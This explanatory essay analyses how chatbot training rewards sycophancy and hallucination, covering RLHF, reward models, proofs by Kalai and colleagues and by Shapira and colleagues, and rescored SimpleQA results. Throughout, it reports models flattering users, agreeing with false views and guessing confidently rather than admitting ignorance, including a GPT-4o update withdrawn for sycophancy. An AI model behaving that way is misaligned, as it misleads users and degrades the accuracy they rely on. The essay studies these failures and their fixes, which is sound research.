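# AI Failures That the Training Objective Rewards: Sycophancy, Hallucination and Whether Patches Can Fix Them

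## What it means for training to reward a failure

A chatbot is a large language model, a program that produces text a word or part of a word at a time, which a developer has trained to respond to people. Two of the best-known faults of chatbots are sycophancy and hallucination. Sycophancy means affirming a user's stated or implied view, or praising the user, when that conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. It should have abstained, which means declining to answer, saying "I don't know" or asking for more information.

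Sycophancy and hallucination may differ from most software faults, which developers simply failed to prevent, because the process that trains a chatbot seems to score these two failures above the behaviour its developers want. People who rate responses tend to favour agreement, and a test that counts only right answers gives no credit for admitting ignorance. If so, the failures may come back when a developer suppresses them without changing the scoring. How far that is true depends on what it means for training to reward something, and therefore on how developers build a chatbot.

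### The stages of building a chatbot

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to raise the probability it assigns to each next word in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began.

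Base models tend to be calibrated, meaning that the confidence they give their answers matches how often they are right. When a calibrated model gives a set of answers 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent of them are correct. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after the later stages of training.

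The next stage is fine-tuning on examples. The developer keeps the next-word objective but now trains the model only on questions with good answers, written by people or other models. This teaches the model to respond in the format of an assistant.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces whole responses, something scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come indirectly from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the pattern. Labellers compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses those comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output a labeller would choose and to score new responses. Reinforcement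 learning then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and human judgment in a labelling task only approximates what users need, the score can keep rising after real quality has begun to fall. Lambert considers this over-optimisation unavoidable with a learned reward.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) compares the trained model with a base policy, which is the model's distribution of responses before the reward optimisation being studied. The base policy is usually a fine-tuned model, so the term does not mean the same thing as "base model". Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes responses towards high reward. Developers commonly limit it with a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

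For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a program checks the response, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one, and returns a yes-or-no signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, notes that flattery can work on a learned scorer but not on a program that runs tests. A checker that gives one point for a right answer and zero for everything else is immune to flattery, but it still gives no credit for "I don't know".

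Finally, the developer chooses which candidate model to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company used at the time: fixed sets of test questions, hands-on trials by staff, safety tests, and A/B tests, in which the company gives a small number of users the new model and looks at their ratings and usage.

The training objective is what training pushes a model to maximise, including the reward signals and the weight given to each. OpenAI says its signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. An answer that users dislike can therefore score well on one signal and badly on another, and the weights determine its total reward.

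### A test for rewarded failures

A rewarded failure is an unwanted behaviour that scores higher under the training objective than the wanted behaviour does in the same situation. An unprevented failure is an unwanted behaviour that the objective neither favours nor penalises enough to remove. We can distinguish them by comparing the scores of the unwanted and wanted responses in the same situation. The situation must include what the model is able to work out, because comparing a bad response with a good one it could not have produced tells us little.

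Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for a paragraph on it for a school talk. One response flatters the user by praising the idea and writes the paragraph. Another explains that the claim is false and offers a corrected version. We can't tell from this description alone which response a reward model will score higher. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) examined existing preference data and reported that a response matching the user's views was more likely to win the comparison. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

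Training can reward flattery on one prompt and penalise it on another. For a set of prompts, the natural summary is the reward gap, which is the average reward for agreeing with a user's false view minus the average reward for correcting it. If the gap is positive, weak optimisation will increase agreement across the set. Shapira and colleagues add that averages can mislead under strong optimisation, when a few flattering responses with extremely high scores may outweigh many ordinary ones.

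The guessed birthday is easier to classify. If the date appears nowhere in the training text, the model can give the right date only by luck, so the comparison is between guessing and abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that a guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Guessing is therefore a rewarded failure under a scorer that counts only right answers. People overlook this incentive when they compare the wrong date with the right one, because the guess then looks like an ordinary mistake that the scorer already penalises. An error penalty, which deducts points for a wrong answer while abstaining scores zero, can make abstaining score better than guessing. It sets a correctness threshold, the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining. The threshold is 50 per cent if an error loses one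 point and 75 per cent if it loses three.

The test is hard to apply to pretraining, because the objective scores the probabilities a model assigns to existing text, not the responses it generates. Pretraining still contributes to the guess. A calibrated model trained on many sentences of the form "she was born on", each followed by a date, will spread its probability over dates, and a date sampled from that distribution will usually be wrong. This is why Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to pretraining and treat its persistence through the later stages as a separate problem.

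A model makes an arithmetic slip when it gives 17 times 24 as 398 instead of 408. A checking program gives a point for 408 and none for 398. The objective already favours the right answer, so training has failed to prevent the slip but does not reward it. A better model can remove such a failure with no change in the scoring. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells a word out before answering, reliably gets such counts right. V3 probably miscounted because it receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as letters.

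The same wrong number can be several failures at once, though. Compared with answering 408, answering 398 is an unprevented failure. If the model's estimated chance of being right was low and it could have said so, stating 398 without qualification is a guess, which accuracy scoring rewards. If the user had first said that the answer was 398, the model may have just agreed. Shapira and colleagues use "sycophantic failure" only for agreement with a false view that the prompt conveys, and they set aside "competency failures", which occur with no such view in the prompt. A practical way to check for sycophancy is to remove the user's opinion and ask again.

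### Where the reward sits

So far, "scores higher" has meant higher under the training signal, whether that is a reward model or a checking program. But developers also choose models by benchmark scores, and customers choose products they like. The training signal, benchmarks and customer preferences can each favour a failure, though not necessarily the same one.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how a benchmark can reward guessing. The model o4-mini answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and abstained on about half. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead despite its many more errors. OpenAI released the more cautious model anyway, which shows that a benchmark's reward for guessing does not always determine what a company releases.

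User approval rewards failures in an even looser sense. People who enjoy being agreed with may rate a model's answers highly, keep using it and pay for it. OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update in April 2025 partly because the users who tried it liked it, then withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

The phrase "the objective rewards it" can refer to any of these. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and a score on a public leaderboard does not change a model by itself. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in effect reply that developers optimise for such scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Lambert likewise describes laboratories "hillclimbing" on benchmarks, and adds that outsiders cannot know which public tests a company used in training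 and which it held back. The training signal may also reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. If so, reforming every leaderboard would leave part of the incentive in place.

Selection can also have some of the same effects as training. Shapira and colleagues analyse a procedure in which the developer draws many responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This amplifies whatever is common among high-scoring responses, much as training does. By the same reasoning, choosing the candidate model with the highest benchmark score favours whatever behaviour the benchmark rewards, though choosing among a few candidates has a much weaker effect than thousands of training updates.

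The term "training objective" is clearest when it refers only to the training signal. Benchmarks and markets put pressure on the developer, but they become part of the objective only when the developer feeds them into training, as when users' thumbs-up clicks are turned into a reward. If the term always covered them, a company that began penalising wrong answers in training but still advertised accuracy would have both changed its objective and kept it the same.

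### The persistence claim

An objective change is a fix that alters which responses score higher during training, for example by penalising agreement with falsehoods. Any other fix is a patch. The persistence claim is that a rewarded failure lasts until the objective is changed, whatever patches are applied, though people who make this claim can mean different things by it.

Many patches reduce failures that training rewards, so it is false that rewarding a failure makes patches useless, which is the strongest reading of the claim. For example, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain when the same model judged its two answers inconsistent. With the patch on, all four models gave fewer wrong answers. Their accuracy also fell, which gives a developer who selects on accuracy a reason to drop the method.

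A more serious version of the argument is that patches work only until optimisation resumes. If flattery is still rewarded more than correction, the next round of training will push the patched model back towards flattery. How far depends on how thorough the patch was. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, training multiplies the odds of agreement by a factor that depends on the rewards and the optimisation pressure. If that factor were ten, a model that agreed with false claims half the time would go to about 91 per cent, while a model that a patch had brought down to 1 per cent would go to about 9 per cent. The patched model would have relapsed but would still be far better than the unpatched one. Enough further pressure would remove this advantage, but a developer who trains once more and stops might reasonably keep the patch.

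In the mildest version of the persistence claim, patches leave some rate of failure that they cannot remove. This version is probably the easiest to believe and the hardest to use, because the same is true of failures that training merely doesn't prevent. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites, alongside the incentive account, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. If that proof applies in practice, some hallucination would remain even if the objective changed. Kalai and colleagues dispute the conclusion, because a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Either way, the failure rate that remains after patching supports the persistence claim only if it is higher than the rate that remains after someone changes the objective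 in an otherwise similar model.

### Patches, objective changes and the cases between

Some fixes are easy to classify. A filter on finished answers is a patch, and so is an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer puts before every conversation. Shapira and colleagues propose an "agreement penalty" that subtracts reward for endorsing the user's stance. This penalty changes the objective wherever it makes the answer that corrects the user score highest.

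Adding corrective examples to the fine-tuning data is harder to classify. If a developer writes ten thousand dialogues in which the assistant politely contradicts a mistaken user, the fine-tuning objective will score such corrections higher. But any reinforcement learning that follows will still reward flattery if its reward model scores the flattering answer above the correction. A fix is best classified by whether it changes the signal blamed for the failure, so in that case the dialogues are a patch. If the same material were added to the comparisons that train the reward model, and the reward model then scored the correction above the flattering answer, that would be an objective change.

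Under that rule, even expensive retraining of the reward model is only a patch if it narrows the reward gap without closing it, because flattery still scores higher. Stopping training early is also a patch, because it weakens optimization pressure without changing which answers score higher. Telling a model in the prompt that wrong answers lose three points is a patch at the moment of use, but deducting those points during training changes the objective if it makes abstaining score higher than guessing.

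These distinctions matter because without them the persistence claim can easily become impossible to disprove. If a fix succeeds and the failure stays away for a year, a defender of the claim can always say that the fix must have changed the objective, since otherwise the failure would have returned. One can avoid this by classifying the fix before looking at the result. This involves scoring a fixed set of paired responses, one wanted and one unwanted, under the old and new training signals, and checking whether the order within pairs changed. Researchers can do this with open models, but only the developer can do it with commercial ones, so the classification of a commercial fix often rests on the company's own description.

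Proofs show what follows from assumptions about scoring, but not whether a real training run meets them. Audits of ratings, reward models or benchmarks can show which response scores higher, but not that a model learned from the difference. Experiments that change only the reward come closest to showing cause, though usually on smaller models than the ones people use. Records of deployed products cover the models people use, but the cause of a failure is hard to isolate because several things tend to change at once and developers seldom publish the training objective.

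## Proofs about guessing: why accuracy scoring favours a wrong answer over none

The claim that training rewards hallucination rests on a mathematical argument that Kalai and colleagues released as a preprint in September 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, teaches at Georgia Tech. They prove that a good base model will state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They also prove that a test which gives no credit for "I don't know" favours guessing, which would explain why later training fails to remove the falsehoods. Either result could be true without the other.

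### Why a good base model makes things up

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model which does well at pretraining will make certain kinds of error. The task of pretraining is to give each piece of text roughly the probability it has in the language as a whole, including true statements that the training text leaves out. The proof needs the condition that the model does this well, because some models never make errors. A program that always outputs "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that recites random passages from an error-free training text, but both do badly at pretraining. Kalai and colleagues set a lower limit on the number of errors by relating generating text to the easier task of answering the question "Is this output valid?"

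Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are plausible errors, drawn at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. We count it as answering "valid" when that probability is above a cutoff, which is one divided by the number of plausible errors, and "invalid" otherwise. The share of items it gets wrong is its misclassification rate. Theorem 1 in the preprint then says:

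error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses ÷ erroneous responses) − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The first correction term is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt. For a birthday in a fixed format, the right date and "I don't know" are valid and the other 364 dates are wrong, so the term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. A true-or-false question has only one wrong response, which makes the term so large that the theorem gives no information about the error rate.

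The second correction, δ, measures miscalibration at the cutoff. The model gives some responses a probability above the cutoff, and δ is the difference between how often the model produces one of those responses and how often the training distribution does.

The bound holds because both kinds of mistake on the test lead to errors in the model's output. When the model rates an error above the cutoff, it also generates that error with at least the cutoff probability. Now suppose it rates some valid statements below the cutoff, and those statements make up 30 per cent of the training distribution. A model that is calibrated at the cutoff will put about 30 per cent of its own output below the cutoff too. Valid statements can account for only a little of that, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so the rest must be errors. The bound includes a factor of two because valid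 and invalid items each make up half of the test.

Birthdays the model has never seen provide a simple check of the theorem. Suppose the text always gives a date, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 of them. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every item and is wrong about all the valid ones. Its misclassification rate is 50 per cent. The theorem then implies an error rate of at least 99.5 per cent, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent. A model that always answers "I don't know" has the same misclassification rate but makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model puts all its probability on a response the text never contains, which makes δ equal to 1.

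Pretraining works against large values of δ. The usual pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which this loss changes when all the probabilities above the cutoff are scaled up or down together. If δ is not zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, so an easy improvement remains. A model that always abstains has an infinite loss, since it gives every real date a probability of zero. Pretraining therefore penalises a model that puts no probability on dates, even though it never scores a false date as an answer.

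This is also why they call hallucination inevitable only for base models. Later stages of training use other objectives, which need not keep δ small, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a finished chatbot must hallucinate.

### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues replace the misclassification rate with the singleton rate, which one can count in the training data. It is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. If 20 per cent of birthday examples are singletons, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong.

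The singletons provide an estimate of how much the model has not seen, using a method due to Alan Turing. The model may still get the singletons themselves right, since a large model may well memorise a date it has seen once. If we remove one example from the data at random, the chance that its person's birthday appears nowhere else is the singleton rate. A new question from the same source is nearly equivalent to the removed example, so about 20 per cent of new questions will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues finish the proof by observing that these unseen birthdays had no influence on training. One can therefore imagine drawing them at random after training, so no algorithm can anticipate them.

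The exact bound subtracts three terms from the singleton rate: the half a percentage point for birthdays, δ, and an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. With a million examples and perfect calibration, the allowance is about 12 points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate falls from 20 per cent to about 8. With a hundred million, the allowance is about 1.5 points and the minimum is 18 per cent. The rule of thumb is therefore close to the proven bound only when there is a lot of data.

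The singleton rate is also close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. The supplement describes an algorithm that memorises every date it has seen and draws a random date for anyone else, and its error rate is barely above the singleton rate. The algorithm sometimes outputs "I don't know" for an unseen person, but only as often as the phrase would appear in text about that person. In pretraining, the model learns how often people write "I don't know", which has little to do with what information the model lacks.

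These results assume that every question has one right answer, that all answers are equally likely and independent of one another, that the text contains no mistakes, and that users ask about people as often as the text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues concede that the last assumption is unrealistic, and expect error rates to be higher where it fails or where the text contains falsehoods. Error rates can be lower where the independence assumption fails. For example, a newspaper that gives someone's age on a particular day narrows down their birthday, and a model that can use such clues will have an error rate below the bound.

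Some base-model errors come from the model's limitations rather than from missing facts. The preprint's example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He" end in the same two words, so the model makes the same prediction for both, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". It will be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences, however much text it trains on. A model that uses the whole sentence as context does not have this limitation. Like DeepSeek-V3's miscounted letters, these errors are unprevented failures.

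### Why guessing beats abstaining

Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better whenever p is above zero, even if p is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues state this as Observation 1 and call the proof trivial. It holds for any model, including one that can search the web, because the search will sometimes find nothing and the grader will still give points for a lucky guess.

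Now suppose that a wrong answer loses L points. Answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than the correctness threshold, t = L/(1 + L). With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer. A penalty of nine points raises the threshold to 90 per cent. A model that is 60 per cent sure of a date gains 0.6 points on average by giving it when L is 0, and 0.2 points when L is 1. It loses 0.6 points on average when L is 3 and 3 points when L is 9, so in those cases it should say "I don't know".

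When a developer adds up a model's results, one good hallucination test does not outweigh dozens of tests that reward guessing over abstaining. Most of the popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined count only right answers, so abstaining when unsure lowers a model's score on them. They compare this with chatbots' tendency to open replies with "Certainly", which one test is enough to fix because dropping the word has no significant effect on other scores.

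Observation 1 explains only part of what people mean by hallucination, because its proof compares answering with abstaining and does not cover how confident an answer sounds. If a grader looks only for the right date, "7 March" and "possibly 7 March, but I'm guessing" earn the same score, so the grader rewards guessing but does not reward or discourage a confident tone. A grader that treats any hedge as an abstention would reward the tone as well. Otherwise the confidence needs a separate explanation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists three sources of overconfidence: human-feedback training that rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct, adjustments during fine-tuning that sharpen a model's probabilities and make it look more certain than it is, and the lack of any mechanism for distinguishing the model's own ignorance from ambiguity in the question.

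### Rescoring two OpenAI models

In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, a small penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. The scores below apply the formula to the percentages that Kalai and colleagues published, in which o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Correctness threshold | o4-mini, per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini, per 100 questions |
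|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 |

The more cautious model overtakes o4-mini once a wrong answer loses about 0.04 points, or one twenty-fifth of what a right answer earns. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06. The penalty is this low because o4-mini answered 51 more questions in every hundred and got only two more right. If we think of o4-mini as the cautious model plus some extra guesses, those guesses were right about 4 per cent of the time, so they would lose points on average under any threshold above 4 per cent. This is only a rough comparison, since the two are different models.

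With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, both models' scores are negative, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat them. The cautious model was right on 22 of the 48 questions it answered, or 46 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent threshold, so it too guessed more than a one-point penalty would justify. But the table applies the penalties after the fact, and a model that knew about a penalty might have answered differently.

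### Stating the penalty in the question

No single penalty suits every use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film date. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to the real harm in each case, so they propose that tests state the penalty instead. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if confidence exceeds a given target, along with the points for a right answer, a mistake and "I don't know". They call this "explicit confidence targets". Such a test has an open rubric, meaning that the scoring rule is part of the question. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75 per cent, but its formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3.) Some exams for people already work this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

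Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the test gives models a single best policy at every penalty level, which is to answer whenever confidence is above the stated target. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often does better when it is light, and one that often abstains does better when it is heavy. No model is then best overall, and developers have no agreed way to choose the rule. Kalai and colleagues call following the stated target behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by asking the same questions with several confidence targets and comparing accuracy and error rates. Kalai and colleagues want the rule added to benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, because separate hallucination benchmarks have had trouble attracting attention.

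However, people who use chatbots rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together doesn't add that a mistake will lose nine points. A model could learn to be careful when a penalty is stated and to guess when it isn't, and good results on open-rubric tests would not reveal this. Somebody therefore has to choose a default threshold for ordinary questions. Kalai and colleagues report that under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be incorrect. But training requires a numerical penalty, and this general preference doesn't specify one.

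### From test scores to trained behaviour

Observation 1 describes what a test-taker should do to maximise its score. A language model follows that strategy only if its training leads it to. Public benchmarks can have that effect only through developers' choices, and the paper has no theorem about how strong that influence is.

Reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers is a more direct case, because the zero-or-one grade changes the model without a developer having to look at a leaderboard. Suppose a model abstains on half its attempts at a question, and its answers are right one time in ten. Its average reward is 0.05. Common algorithms make responses more likely if they score above the average and less likely if they score below it. Answers score 0.1 on average and abstentions score zero, so the model will, on average, abstain less after each update. The same is true for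 any chance of success above zero.

The effect should be weakest on the most hopeless questions. Many of these algorithms compare a batch of attempts at the same question. If a model guesses an unknown birthday 16 times at random, it has only about a 4 per cent chance of getting the date right at least once. In the other 96 per cent of batches, every attempt scores zero, so no response beats the average and the batch does not discourage abstention. The direct reward for guessing therefore comes mainly from questions that the model sometimes gets right. To explain invented birthdays, the habit of guessing would have to spread from those questions to the hopeless ones. That seems likely enough, but Observation 1 does not prove it, and experiments would be needed to test it.

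### Is hallucination inevitable anyway?

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable, which might seem to make the scoring irrelevant. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a hallucination as an inconsistency between a computable model's output and a computable function that gives the true answer. It uses results from learning theory to show that no language model can learn every computable function, so any model that people use as a general problem solver will sometimes be wrong. Proofs of this kind use a diagonal argument. Given a list of all the possible models, one can construct a function that differs from the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on, so that no model on the list matches it.

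Read literally, the definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless the true function outputs it. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable because they count abstention as valid. These positions are compatible. No model can answer every question correctly, but that doesn't mean it has to answer the ones it would get wrong.

A diagonal argument also doesn't show how often the failures occur, since the questions it constructs may be ones that nobody ever asks. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) raises this objection to the proof by Xu and colleagues, and its title states its conclusion. Banerjee and colleagues instead reduce the detection of hallucinations to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program. *On the Fundamental Impossibility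 of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets that result as a limit on exhaustive fact-checking, and adds an impossibility theorem about how models produce answers. Since these proofs hold under every scoring rule, they can't show how much changing the training objective would help.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply to the OpenAI argument point by point in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They attribute hallucination to the transformer, the neural-network design behind current chatbots. They argue that a transformer can only continue text coherently, so it produces plausible fiction where its training data is sparse. In their view, it has no mechanism for withholding an answer, so it can only do what OpenAI calls guessing.

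Ackermann and Emanuilov's account of where fabrications come from is closer to the one they criticise than they suggest, since the singleton theorem is also about sparse data. But Theorem 1 applies to any model that fits the distribution of text, transformer or not, so it is hard to blame one design. The claim that a transformer cannot withhold an answer is also weak. "I don't know" is a string of words like any other, and Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves describe abstention as a pattern a model can learn from training data. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained about half the time.

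Researchers also disagree over whether a model can abstain on the right questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a transformer's probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not what the model knows. They may be right, but to apply a correctness threshold, a model needs only some internal quantity that tracks how often it is right, whether or not that counts as knowledge. There is evidence that such quantities exist. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, and Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research, including a 2022 paper by Kadavath and others, in which models' internal activations helped to predict whether their answers were correct. Recognising a limit can also be easier than answering. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model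 that knows a little has to estimate how confident to be in its answer.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also built and tested what they call a Licensing Oracle, an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured body of facts and makes the model abstain when a claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests, and conclude that only an external check can eliminate hallucination. The result is good evidence that such a check works where the stored facts cover the question, but it does not show that changing the reward is useless. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that incentives may make guesses less frequent.

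They have a stronger case on eliminating hallucination altogether. An error penalty discourages a model from answering when its confidence is low, but does nothing about falsehoods it is sure of. A perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 90 per cent confident can still get up to one answer in ten wrong. If the model is overconfident, and three in ten of the answers it rates at 90 per cent are wrong, the threshold will still let all of them through.

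## Proofs about agreement: how a small bias in ratings grows during training

Scoring answers for accuracy favours guessing, no matter who grades them. Whether human feedback favours flattery depends on which responses the raters liked, so there is no comparable proof that it must. In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Shapira and colleagues instead prove how a given preference for agreement changes a model's behaviour.

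### From comparisons to rewards

To turn raters' choices between pairs into a reward for each response, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each response y a reward r(y), and assumes that the chance of y beating another response y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

chance that raters prefer y to y′ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

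If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one unit raises a response's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two units raises it to 88 per cent. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of being preferred by e (about 2.72). The developer fits the reward model by finding the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the predicted chances, so only differences between rewards matter.

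The formula also works in reverse, converting preferences into rewards. If raters prefer a flattering response to a correction 55 per cent of the time, the flattering response's reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. A developer reading through the comparisons could easily miss such a weak preference.

### From rewards to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues next treat the reward as fixed and work out what training does with it. Since the developer also penalises drift from the base policy, training maximises

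average reward − (1/β) × drift

Here β is the optimisation pressure, and raising it lowers the penalty for drifting from the base policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this drift. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the responses that the new policy gives.

If training could set the probability of every response separately, the best policy would be

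new probability of y = base probability of y × e^(βr(y)) ÷ Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's responses. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. To prove that this policy is the best, Shapira and colleagues show that the quantity being maximised equals a constant minus 1/β times the divergence from this policy. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when two policies are identical, so every other policy does worse.

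The formula only reweights what the base policy already does, so a response with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Reweighting can also turn a weak preference among raters into a large change in behaviour. Training multiplies the odds of one response against another by e^(β × difference in reward), which under Bradley-Terry equals the odds that raters prefer the first response to the second, raised to the power β. Suppose the base policy flatters 30 per cent of the time, raters prefer flattery to correction a constant 55 per cent of the time, and all flattering responses earn the same reward, as do all corrections. After training, the model flatters 34 per cent of the time when β is 1, 54 per cent when β is 5 and 76 per cent when β is 10.

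Real responses don't all earn the same reward, and Theorem 1 in the paper covers the general case. Let g be any bounded score for a behaviour, such as 1 for a response that agrees with the user's false view and 0 for one that doesn't. Then:

change in the average of g = covariance of g and e^(βr) ÷ Z

The covariance is positive when g and e^(βr) tend to be high in the same responses. The reweighting formula gives the average of g after training as the base policy's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g and putting both terms over Z leaves a numerator that is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of covariance.

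Both the covariance and Z are computed under the base policy, so a developer could in principle predict the change before training by sampling responses and scoring them. The theorem also applies when raters don't like agreement for its own sake. If a base policy's flattering answers are also its best written, a reward for good writing will increase flattery.

### The binary case and a worked example

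Suppose every response either agrees with the user's false view or corrects it. Let p be the share of the base policy's responses that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting responses. After reweighting, agreeing responses have a total weight of p × m₁ and correcting ones have (1 − p) × m₀. The two weights add up to Z, so

new agreement rate = p × m₁ ÷ (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

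Subtracting p and simplifying gives

change in agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. When the pressure is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the condition reduces to the reward gap being positive.

Suppose the base policy agrees with a false view 30 per cent of the time, agreement earns one more unit of reward than correction, and the pressure is 1. If we set the reward for correction to zero, m₀ is 1 and m₁ is about 2.72. The agreeing responses then have a weight of 0.3 × 2.72, or 0.82, and the correcting responses have a weight of 0.7. The new agreement rate is 0.82 ÷ 1.52, or about 54 per cent. If the base policy agrees only 1 per cent of the time, the weights are 0.027 and 0.99, and the agreement rate rises to about 2.7 per cent.

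The table applies the same formula at higher pressures, with the reward gap still at one unit.

| Agreement before training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 3 | Pressure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 90% | 98% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 94% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 13% |

Only the product of pressure and reward matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the pressure. Two rounds of training at a pressure of 1 also have the same effect as one round at a pressure of 2, provided the second round uses the same rewards and takes the model trained in the first round as its base policy.

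### What knowledge protects against

The term p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy almost never agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model which is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user's stance, has almost no sycophancy for training to amplify. This is true at moderate pressure, but the bottom rows of the table show that a model which agrees 1 per cent of the time before training still ends up agreeing most of the time if the pressure is 5.

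Factual sycophancy could therefore become less common even if the objective stays the same. If better pretraining lowered the base rate from 30 to 1 per cent, the rate after training at a pressure of 1 would fall from 54 to 2.7 per cent, with the same raters and rewards. The objective would still reward sycophancy, but users would seldom see it. This counts against the stronger forms of the persistence claim. It also makes a decline in factual sycophancy from one model to the next poor evidence that the developer changed the objective.

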